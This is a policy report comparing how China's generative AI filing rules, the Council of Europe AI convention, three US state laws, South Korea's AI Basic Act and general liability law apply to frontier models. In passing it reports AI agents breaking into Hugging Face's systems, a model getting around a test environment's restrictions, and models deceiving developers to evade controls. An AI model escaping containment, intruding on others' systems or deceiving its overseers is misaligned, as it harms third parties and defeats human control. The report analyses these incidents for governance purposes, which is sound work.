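The standard, translated into English by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", a heading that includes subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive services such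 as medical advice. Heron's developer has to meet the following figures.

| What the company checks | Minimum amount | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample, before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data | 4,000 items of each type by hand, and 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |
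| Answers to questions on the 31 risks | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of 2,000 | 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The questions in the last row cover China's political system, history, culture and national heroes, as well as gender, age and health. A model that refuses all sensitive questions cannot pass. The company also needs to keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, update it every week, and add to the question banks every month.

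What happens next is less certain, because the CAC has published little about it. The fullest account, Bit Wise's pseudonymous article *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* in the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on official documents and on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Heron's developer would start with the ordinary algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. It would then make a second, much harder filing that applies only to generative AI, submitting its self-assessment report, service agreement, data annotation rules, keyword list and test questions. It would also create test accounts so that officials, or an agency working for them, could question Heron directly. If the testers disliked the answers, the developer would fine-tune Heron and they would test it again.

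Some lawyers told Bit Wise that provincial offices test models themselves, while others said these offices only pass the documents on. According to a press article reproduced in Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, the local office forwards each application to the central CAC for final approval.

Once Heron is public, its developer must monitor what users type and suspend service to those who repeatedly enter illegal content. When Heron produces such content, the company must stop it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities. The company must also repeat its internal safety assessment after every important update. Article 19 of the Interim Measures lets inspectors require the company to explain its training data and algorithms and to give them technical help. If the company breaks the Measures in a way that no other statute punishes, officials can warn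 it, criticise it publicly or order a correction, and in serious cases suspend the service. The Measures themselves contain no fine comparable to the EU's 3% of turnover.

Apps that use Heron's model must also show users the model's name and its filing or registration number. This requirement appears in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice of filed services.

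### The most exercised regime

The CAC has checked more AI products before release than any other authority. By 31 October 2026 it had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services, and local offices had registered 955 applications that use a filed model. Earlier totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026).

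| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC had already accepted about 1,100 services when the EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. It has also acted after release. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI applications, it dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to Merits & Tree. With this much practice, the CAC knows how to obtain access to a model, test it with questions and send it back to its developer.

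The totals are less informative about frontier models than their size suggests. ABC Color notes that they don't match the number of models or companies, since one company can file several services. Most of the 1,245 are probably far from the frontier. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how often it rejects a service or why.

### Registration or licence

The Chinese rules call filing *bei'an*, which means putting something on record. The 2022 provisions used the word literally, since a company could launch its service and file up to ten working days later. The 2023 Interim Measures refer to the same procedure. Their Article 23 deals separately with services that need an administrative permit under other laws, which suggests that the drafters did not regard filing as a permit.

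Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in a passage quoted by Bit Wise that regulators treated registration "more like a licensing regime" by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang came to nearly the opposite conclusion, citing lawyers who observed that many companies no longer needed a licence before launch and now only had to register their security assessments with the local CAC.

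Bit Wise's interviews mostly support Sheehan. Officials got access to models before release and could keep a service offline, and some companies went through several rounds of changes. Zhang's reading has some support too. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and apply again. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce its costs, and the number of filings has since risen more than sixfold, from 190. That growth would be hard to explain if officials routinely blocked services, but it is equally consistent with a licensing system that has become faster.

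The label makes little difference to a company waiting to launch. It matters more for the test of staying power, because published rules only partly determine the outcome. The standard specifies what a company must test and what score it must reach. But the Measures set no deadline for the CAC to answer and list no grounds for refusal, and the lawyers described a procedure that was changing from month to month. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, uses this history to warn that reviewing frontier models before release in the United States could turn into a veto over their output. His concern is political control, but for keeping a dangerous model off the market, the power to withhold approval is an advantage, provided that officials test for the right dangers.

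### What the tests look for

Nearly all of the published tests are about content. The standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions. In a bank of that size, it assigns at least 1,130 to particular risks, and 850 of these, about three quarters, concern socialist core values or discrimination. The standard's 31 risks do not include a model's ability to break into computer networks, help someone make a pathogen or escape its operator's control. Some weapons questions could come under "terrorism", "national security" or the catch-all item for other illegal content, and a careful company would include them. The standard's cybersecurity rules protect the model against backdoors, data theft and malicious inputs, but they don't measure what the model could do to other people's systems.

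The pass marks are also a poor fit for rare but severe harms. Suppose that Heron's developer writes only the minimum of 50 questions on terrorism in a bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that gave a dangerous answer to every one, and safe answers to everything else, would score about 97.5% and pass easily. It could also pass the refusal test. Only 20 of the 500 questions that a model should refuse have to be about terrorism, so a model that answered all 20 and refused the rest would score 96%, one point above the pass mark. Averaging makes little sense for instructions that could kill thousands of people if a model gave them once, though it is reasonable for offensive remarks, where fewer is better.

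The standard is also limited because it relies on a model's answers to questions. To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers have to give it tools and a target and let it work, perhaps for hours. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face through a long series of actions, and a bank of questions would have been unlikely to reveal that they could do this.

Officials may test for more than the standard requires. The CAC has not disclosed what it looks for in its tests, but all the insiders Bit Wise interviewed said content came first. Bit Wise also notes that a licensing system could later become a stronger tool for governing frontier risks. The CAC already has access to models before release and can delay them, so to govern those risks it would need new tests and people able to run them rather than new powers over public-facing services.

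### Models outside the filing system

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model far more capable than anything on the market and use it internally for months to write code and run experiments before any filing duty arose. It could also launch the model abroad first. Bit Wise expected some companies to do this while they waited for approval, or to focus on business customers, although officials have sometimes applied the filing duty to business products too.

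One newer rule does apply to development. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* translates a draft that would require companies and universities to submit the AI models they create to an internal or outside ethics committee. The committee would have to confirm that the technology endangers neither human life nor the Communist Party-led social order. China issued the final trial version in April 2026. Ethics review covers models that the Interim Measures exempt, but a committee appointed by the company is a weaker check than a regulator with a test account.

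Open-weight models fit the rules badly. The Interim Measures do not mention the publication of weights. If Heron's developer published the model's weights, a company that used them for a public chatbot in China would need its own filing, but a person who ran the model privately or a company that served customers in Europe would not.

The tests still offer some protection here. The standard measures the model's direct output, before any other software processes it, so a developer can't pass by putting a keyword filter in front of an unsafe model. Any restraint the developer trained into Heron stays in the weights when someone downloads them. But someone can then remove it by fine-tuning, and the CAC would have no service to suspend in response.

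This gap matters more in China than elsewhere because many of its leading developers publish their models' weights. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Open weights can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the July break-in after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) found that a Chinese plan for future standards reflected growing concern about abuse of open-source models.

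### Guidance and drafts on frontier risks

Chinese officials have written about frontier risks at length, but mostly in non-binding documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published under the CAC's guidance in September 2024, raised the possibility that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A second version a year later added the scenario of a sudden leap in an AI's intelligence. It also warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed that developers remove such material from training data (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The filing standard has no measure of this kind, and the law does not require companies to follow the Framework.

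In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The guidelines ask developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users to keep the final say over its decisions. Such guidelines influence companies that need a regulator's goodwill, but they are weaker than a regulation. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*.

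China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI called the first of its kind in the world. It is unclear whether the standard will address loss of control in any depth. A related report from the standards committee proposes eight standards for agents, but according to Concordia AI's newsletter, it concentrates on more immediate risks such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one agent to another. The report does include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

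Other drafts are broader but not aimed at frontier models. China Briefing describes a proposed standard that would sort AI applications into five security levels and list risks including physical harm and influence on how people think. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* on a state-led safety benchmark for large models, which covers concerns such as leaked data and invented facts.

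In the meantime, courts have had to rely on existing law. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court told judges to decide most AI cases by asking who was at fault, considering the system's autonomy, the seriousness of the risk and which precautions were feasible. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises that documented safeguards will strengthen a company's defence, which gives developers a reason to test for dangers the filing standard doesn't cover.

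A general law could close more of the gaps. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said that China would speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). He described safety standards covering models from development through operation and said that developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*. Standards of that scope could reach the models that Article 2 now exempts. The government plans to keep encouraging open AI development under its five-year plan to 2030, so a ban on publishing the weights of capable models looks unlikely.

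## What the Council of Europe convention would bind states to do

The Council of Europe's AI convention places duties only on the states that ratify it, and on the EU, which can join in its own right. A company therefore cannot breach it, whereas one that breaks China's filing rules or the EU AI Act has to answer to a regulator. The convention would affect a frontier developer only through the laws, contracts or policies that a government adopted to comply with it. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) finds that the convention does not address corporate responsibility.

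*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) traces the choice of a framework convention to a feasibility study of December 2020. A framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states wide discretion in applying them, whereas an ordinary convention would have contained concrete obligations and given rights to individuals. The study gave three reasons in favor of the framework form: detailed duties might be premature, more states would accept general ones, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

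### Governments, their contractors and other companies

Article 3 of the convention requires each party to apply it to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). If a ministry hires a contractor to screen benefit claims with a chatbot built on a frontier model, the convention applies in full to the ministry and to the contractor's work for it. The model's developer has no duty of its own, but the ministry might need test results and documentation from it, and would probably ask for them in the contract.

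Most of a frontier developer's work, such as training models and selling access to them, involves no public authority. For this work, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and must declare how it will do so. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles and obligations, while Ukraine chose other measures, according to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database on Overheid.nl. A party can change its declaration at any time.

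Stoyanova finds it hard to say how the two options differ in practice. Under the treaty's official explanatory report, states can meet the duty through administrative or even voluntary measures. A government could therefore argue that it had complied by getting its AI companies to sign a non-binding pledge. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports a similar criticism from when the treaty opened for signature. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought the treaty's opt-in design made it not especially binding.

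The convention also has no category for the most capable models. Its definition of an AI system covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. That includes both a chatbot built on a frontier model and a simple program that ranks job applications. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left the convention out of its survey for this reason. Eight of the jurisdictions it studied had negotiated or signed the convention, but the paper concluded that this gave none of them an obligation aimed at general-purpose AI.

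### What the negotiators removed

Early drafts, published in 2022 and early 2023, were stricter. Stoyanova compares them with the final text.

| Subject | Early drafts | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Same rules for public and private actors | Each state chooses how to address private-sector risks |
| People affected by AI | Rights to see records, to human review and to know that they are dealing with AI | Duties on states to provide information, complaint procedures and, where appropriate, notice |
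| Levels of risk | "Significant" and "unacceptable" | No levels; measures vary with severity and probability |
| Bans | Bans on systems with unacceptable risks | A duty to assess whether certain uses need a ban |

The states negotiated in confidence, so the published documents do not show who wanted these changes. Some commentators blame the United States and other non-members for weakening the safeguards, but Stoyanova thinks the influence of any one state is hard to document.

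She doesn't regard every change as a loss, and thinks the lack of risk levels does not weaken the convention's obligations. Under the AI Act, a provider can keep a system out of the high-risk class by showing, for example, that it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The convention has no such class, so there is no similar way to exclude a system. Her argument is reasonable for systems that help to decide asylum claims, but less persuasive for frontier models, because the AI Act places them in a separate class with specific duties that have no equivalent in the convention.

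### Security, defence and research

National defence is outside the convention. A party also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Reiners pointed out that these exclusions would leave Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza unaffected. They matter for frontier models because governments treat some of the most dangerous capabilities, especially offensive cyber capabilities, as security matters. An intelligence agency could use a model to break into foreign networks without any of the convention's assessments or oversight.

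The research exclusion covers systems "not yet made available for use", which would include a model still in training. It has an exception for testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which AI agents escaped and broke into another company's servers might fall under this exception if the servers held people's private data. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a model that its developer uses only inside the company, because Article 3 does not define "made available".

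Parties must also exchange information, "as appropriate", about AI's effects on human rights, including risks that have arisen in research. This duty covers even research that the convention otherwise excludes, so one government might have to warn others about a dangerous test result.

### Risk assessment, bans and remedies

Article 16 comes closest to the AI Act's safety duties. Each party must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must apply throughout a system's life and include monitoring and documentation. "Where appropriate", they must also require testing before first use and after significant changes.

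Article 16 could cover catastrophic risks, though it doesn't mention weapons or loss of control. A model that helped someone release a pathogen would threaten the right to life, and a government that took the article seriously would have to consider this. But the article sets no standard for testing, deadline for reporting incidents or limit on acceptable risk. It also requires states to consider a system's "intended use", which is of limited help with a general-purpose model whose developer can't list all its uses.

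The convention requires each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on certain uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The party may then decide against a ban. Because the clause concerns uses of AI, it does not require parties to consider pausing the training of more powerful models.

The provisions on remedies are written for people affected by a decision. If a ministry's chatbot wrongly rejects a benefit claim, the claimant should be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the decision. States have this duty only to the extent that their other international obligations already require a remedy. The duty would do little about a model that is dangerous but has not yet harmed anyone, because nobody would have a decision to contest.

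### Who would check compliance

Each party must have at least one independent oversight body with the powers, expertise and resources to do its job. This is one of the convention's more demanding requirements, because a government with no AI regulator would have to create one or give the task to an existing authority.

The parties would meet as the Conference of the Parties, which could recommend how to interpret the convention, help settle disputes and consider amendments. Each party would report to it within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. The Conference could not fine a state or order it to change its laws, and states that disagreed about the convention would have to negotiate or settle the dispute by other peaceful means.

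The Conference might still matter for frontier models, because the preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. The parties could use one to add the capability tests or incident deadlines that the convention lacks. Amending the convention would be harder, since an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

### One ratification out of five

None of these duties applies yet, because the convention has only one of the five ratifications it needs. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026), but the EU's ratification does not count towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states. After the last necessary ratification, three months must pass, and the convention then enters into force on the first day of the following month.

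Overheid.nl listed no further ratifications on 23 October. Even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

Some websites nevertheless describe the treaty as law. Werner updated *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) in August 2025 to claim that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified it and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The United Kingdom and Norway have only signed it, and neither France nor any other EU member state has signed separately from the EU.

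The signatories are the EU, 15 members of the Council of Europe and five other states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru also took part in the negotiations, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), and could sign at any time. China did not take part. It could join only by invitation after the treaty enters into force, and every existing party would have to agree.

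### The EU's declaration

When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies through the AI Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which asked the member states to approve ratification, also started from the Act and its harmonised rules.

The convention currently adds no duties for a company that sells a frontier model in the EU. The company's obligations still come from the AI Act, overseen by the AI Office, so the convention and the Act largely provide a single layer of protection inside the EU.

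If the EU later repealed or badly weakened the AI Act, the convention would still require it to address the risks from companies in some other way. That requirement would be loose, since the EU could replace its declaration and rely on "other appropriate measures" instead. The Omnibus, which postponed the Act's high-risk rules, took effect about ten weeks after the EU ratified the convention. The convention's duties did not stand in the way of the delay because the convention was not in force.

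### A common floor or a statement of support

The case for the convention is therefore mostly about countries outside the EU. When the EU signed, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wrote that the AI Act "goes global", as Eunews reported. Reiners similarly described the EU's aim as to "internationalise the AI Act". However, a state can ratify the convention without copying any of the Act's rules on frontier models. The convention sets a minimum, and parties may protect people more than it requires. The only reservation it permits concerns the division of powers in federal states, so a government cannot ratify it and opt out of the article on remedies, for example.

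GPPi considers the treaty's flexible, technology-neutral principles a strength because they can outlast particular technologies, but it expects the exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effectiveness. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* likewise praises a "commendable multilateral achievement" but criticises the "get-out clause" for the private sector. More ratifications would not resolve either criticism, because both concern the treaty's text.

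Courts might give the principles more force than governments do. Stoyanova argues that principles such as transparency, accountability and human dignity could help develop more concrete human rights standards for AI. The European Convention on Human Rights, also a Council of Europe treaty, already regulates companies indirectly by obliging states to protect people from them. A judge could use the AI convention to decide whether a state had done enough. This argument is limited because, under the explanatory report, the AI convention is not intended to create new human rights. Court cases are also slow, and most begin after somebody has suffered harm.

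According to Portfolio, the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It is hard law in form because it is a treaty rather than a recommendation or an ethics code. So far it mainly expresses support for an idea, because its institutions have not started work. Governments that sign gain a reputation for backing the first binding AI treaty without having to change their laws in any detail.

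Jimoh gives signature some weight, since signatories must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. This duty is very weak for frontier models, because the treaty leaves governments so much choice that doing nothing about these models would hardly defeat its purpose. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* cites the United States as an example of attempts to roll back human rights protections in AI governance, and observes that the convention did not prevent this.

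Ratification is slow partly because it can require a vote in parliament, agreement between ministries and new domestic rules. Governments may also be wary of a Conference that could gradually narrow their freedom to regulate, especially if their competitors don't join. The EU's position fits this explanation, because the EU already had the AI Act and had little to change.

If four more signatories ratify, the Conference will start work and the convention will be more than symbolic. Its effect on frontier developers will still depend on what each government declares about private companies. The United States, home to Anthropic and OpenAI, signed in September 2024 without making such a declaration, and would have to make one if it ratified.

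## Other binding laws: US states, South Korea and general liability

Congress has passed no safety law for frontier models, so the binding US rules come from the states. California legislated first, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with acts that copy much of its text. South Korea has a national law based on the same compute threshold. Older, general laws on negligence, defective products and computer crime also apply to AI developers, and could in principle make some of the AI-specific legislation unnecessary.

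### Three state laws from one template

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

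The act's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The risk is "catastrophic" only if the model has also given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, repeat these definitions almost word for word.

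| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | South Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | 10^26 FLOP, plus further criteria |
| Revenue test for the full duties | Over $500 million a year | Same | Same | None for the safety duties |
| Publication | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, but framework only from 2028 | Notices and labels for users; safety reports go to the ministry |
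| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | No fixed deadline |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 30 million won (about $20,300) |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year |

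The main duty in all three states is to publish a safety framework. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model. It may do this in the model card, which most developers already publish at release.

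SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and the state can fine it for failing to. This gives some legal force to company policies that would otherwise be voluntary. A developer can still weaken its framework, for example by dropping a promise to withhold dangerous models, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A California State Assembly analysis of the bill confirms that it sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A minimal framework is therefore lawful if the developer follows it. New York requires slightly more, since its frameworks must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk makes the documents somewhat more reliable, though developers have a defence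 if their statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

### What counts as an incident

The reporting deadlines are short, especially New York's 72 hours, but they apply only to a "critical safety incident", which the three acts define narrowly. Theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only other incidents that count are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is excluded.

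Someone could therefore steal the weights of the world's most capable model without triggering a reporting deadline in California or New York. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice would have to report the same theft within five days. An agent's break-in at another company, like the one at Hugging Face in July, would also fall outside the state definitions unless somebody was hurt, the losses were enormous or the agent had deceived its developer in the way the acts describe. The narrow definition spares the states many trivial reports, but it also excludes the near misses from which a regulator could learn most.

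### Where New York and Illinois go further

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), this version is closer to California's law than earlier ones but gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with this office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. This gives the office a steady income and a contact at each company. But the statement lists only the company's owners, addresses and contacts and contains nothing about the safety of its models, so the requirement is a form of company registration, far short of the testing that Chinese officials carry out.

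Illinois requires a similar statement, renewed every year, and adds an audit. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party each year to check whether they have complied with the framework and disclosure duties. The auditor must have expertise in frontier safety and gets access to unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. In July 2026, DLA Piper (2026) described this as the only third-party audit requirement in any US AI law, but noted that Virginia had told its officials to study a system of independent verification.

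The audit addresses a common complaint about disclosure laws, that nobody checks what the companies write. The auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether the developer did what its framework promised, but does not have to test the model. A company that promises little could therefore pass every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes another effect of the audit rule. All three states let a developer meet some duties by following an equivalent federal regime, but Illinois will accept only a regime that also requires independent audits.

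According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three states' laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. However, the states could have difficulty collecting a penalty from a company in Hangzhou.

### Penalties and the public record

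California's maximum penalty of $1 million is about 13 minutes' revenue for a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion. The EU's maximum for the same company would be 1,200 times as high. A court could raise the California total by finding several violations, but a developer in a hurry could still treat it as a minor cost of releasing a model early. Bad publicity and the prospect of a lawsuit by the attorney general probably deter such companies more than the money. The penalty clauses for reporting failures also apply only to large developers. A start-up with little revenue that uses investors' money to train a model above the threshold has to report incidents, but faces no civil penalty under these clauses if it does not.

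Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties under SB 53. The law also keeps incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use and employees' complaints out of public records. Outsiders can therefore judge compliance mainly by comparing a company's published framework with what it visibly does. California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries on 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

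Employees may be the better source of information. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who manage critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Illinois has a similar ban on retaliation, but New York's act has no section on retaliation.

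### South Korea's act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and officials presented its safety duties for the most powerful systems as a world first. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that operators of "high-performance" AI may have to carry out a risk management plan and user protection measures throughout a system's life and report on them. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the act also covers foreign companies whose systems may affect users in Korea. Those without a Korean office must appoint a local representative once they pass a trillion won (about $662 million) in total revenue, ten billion won in AI revenue, or a million daily users in the country.

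On paper this is broader than any of the American laws, but it is doubtful how far it applies to actual models. Besides compute, the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, lists the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights as criteria. Just before the act took effect, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That may no longer be true, because models have become larger since then and Crowell & Moring count a handful above 10^26 operations.

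South Korea's enforcement is deliberately light. The science ministry must first order a company to correct a failing and can fine it only if it ignores the order. For a company with $40 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine equals about 16 seconds' revenue. During the grace period, the ministry will generally not investigate or fine anyone unless there is serious social harm, such as loss of life.

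Korean critics complain that the AI Basic Act leaves it unclear who owes which duties, and that it lacks procedures for establishing responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acting by itself causes an accident, 김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. The government plans to amend the act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except in defence and national security, which the act excludes and for which the government wants separate legislation, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

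### The argument from general law

Most countries also have general rules on who pays for an accident, and these have some advantages over AI-specific laws. They have no compute threshold, so they apply equally to small and large models. They don't need a specialist regulator, and liability grows with the harm instead of stopping at $1 million.

Suppose an AI agent working for a customer breaks into a hospital's network and disables its pharmacy system, and two patients die. In a negligence claim, the families would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the deaths. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits for breaches of their acts, but all three state acts preserve existing remedies under other law. The acts could also help the families prove negligence. If the developer had skipped a test that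 its published framework promised, the families could use the framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

In the EU, claimants might not need to prove carelessness. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused the damage, however careful it was. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include a developer whose model is part of another company's system. A defendant can avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. Developers of frontier models would have an obvious reason to use it, since nobody fully understands how the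 models work.

The directive allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury, damage to their property and loss of data that they did not use professionally. The hospital could not use it to recover the cost of rebuilding its network, nor could a company in Hugging Face's position. Such a business would have to rely on contract or national negligence law, and courts in several countries often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss.

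Computer-crime law seems a closer fit for an agent that hacks, but liability depends on what people intended. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. It clearly covers a person who tells a model to break into a bank's computers. But an engineer whose agents leave a test environment overnight and enter another company's servers probably did not intend that access, and a model cannot be a defendant. The act also lets victims sue the offender, but it expressly excludes claims for the negligent design of software, which is the claim a victim of a runaway agent would want to bring.

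### Causation, missing defendants and very large losses

Even where the law provides a claim, proving causation can be hard. The developer in the hospital case could blame the customer's instructions, the company that built the agent or the hospital's outdated software. New York's act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. The families would need logs and test results that only the developer holds, and experts to interpret them. The EU directive eases this problem by allowing a court to order a defendant to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Negligence claimants in the United States can also demand documents, but they generally still have to prove the causal link.

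Victims of some harms cannot find anyone to sue. A criminal might remove the safeguards from downloaded weights, run them on rented servers and leave no trace of which model he used. The victims could sue the company that published the weights only if they could identify it, and the company would then argue that the criminal caused the harm. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Large-scale manipulation of opinion is even harder to litigate, because each person's beliefs change only slightly and no court could trace that change to a particular model.

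Liability's greatest weakness for catastrophes is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could spend $100 million on a safeguard that lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The safeguard is worth 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, to society, which is ten times its cost. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so the safeguard reduces its expected damages by only 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million. A developer that considered only liability would not buy it. Compulsory insurance would reduce the gap, but SB 53 does not require any, and insurers' capital is also limited.

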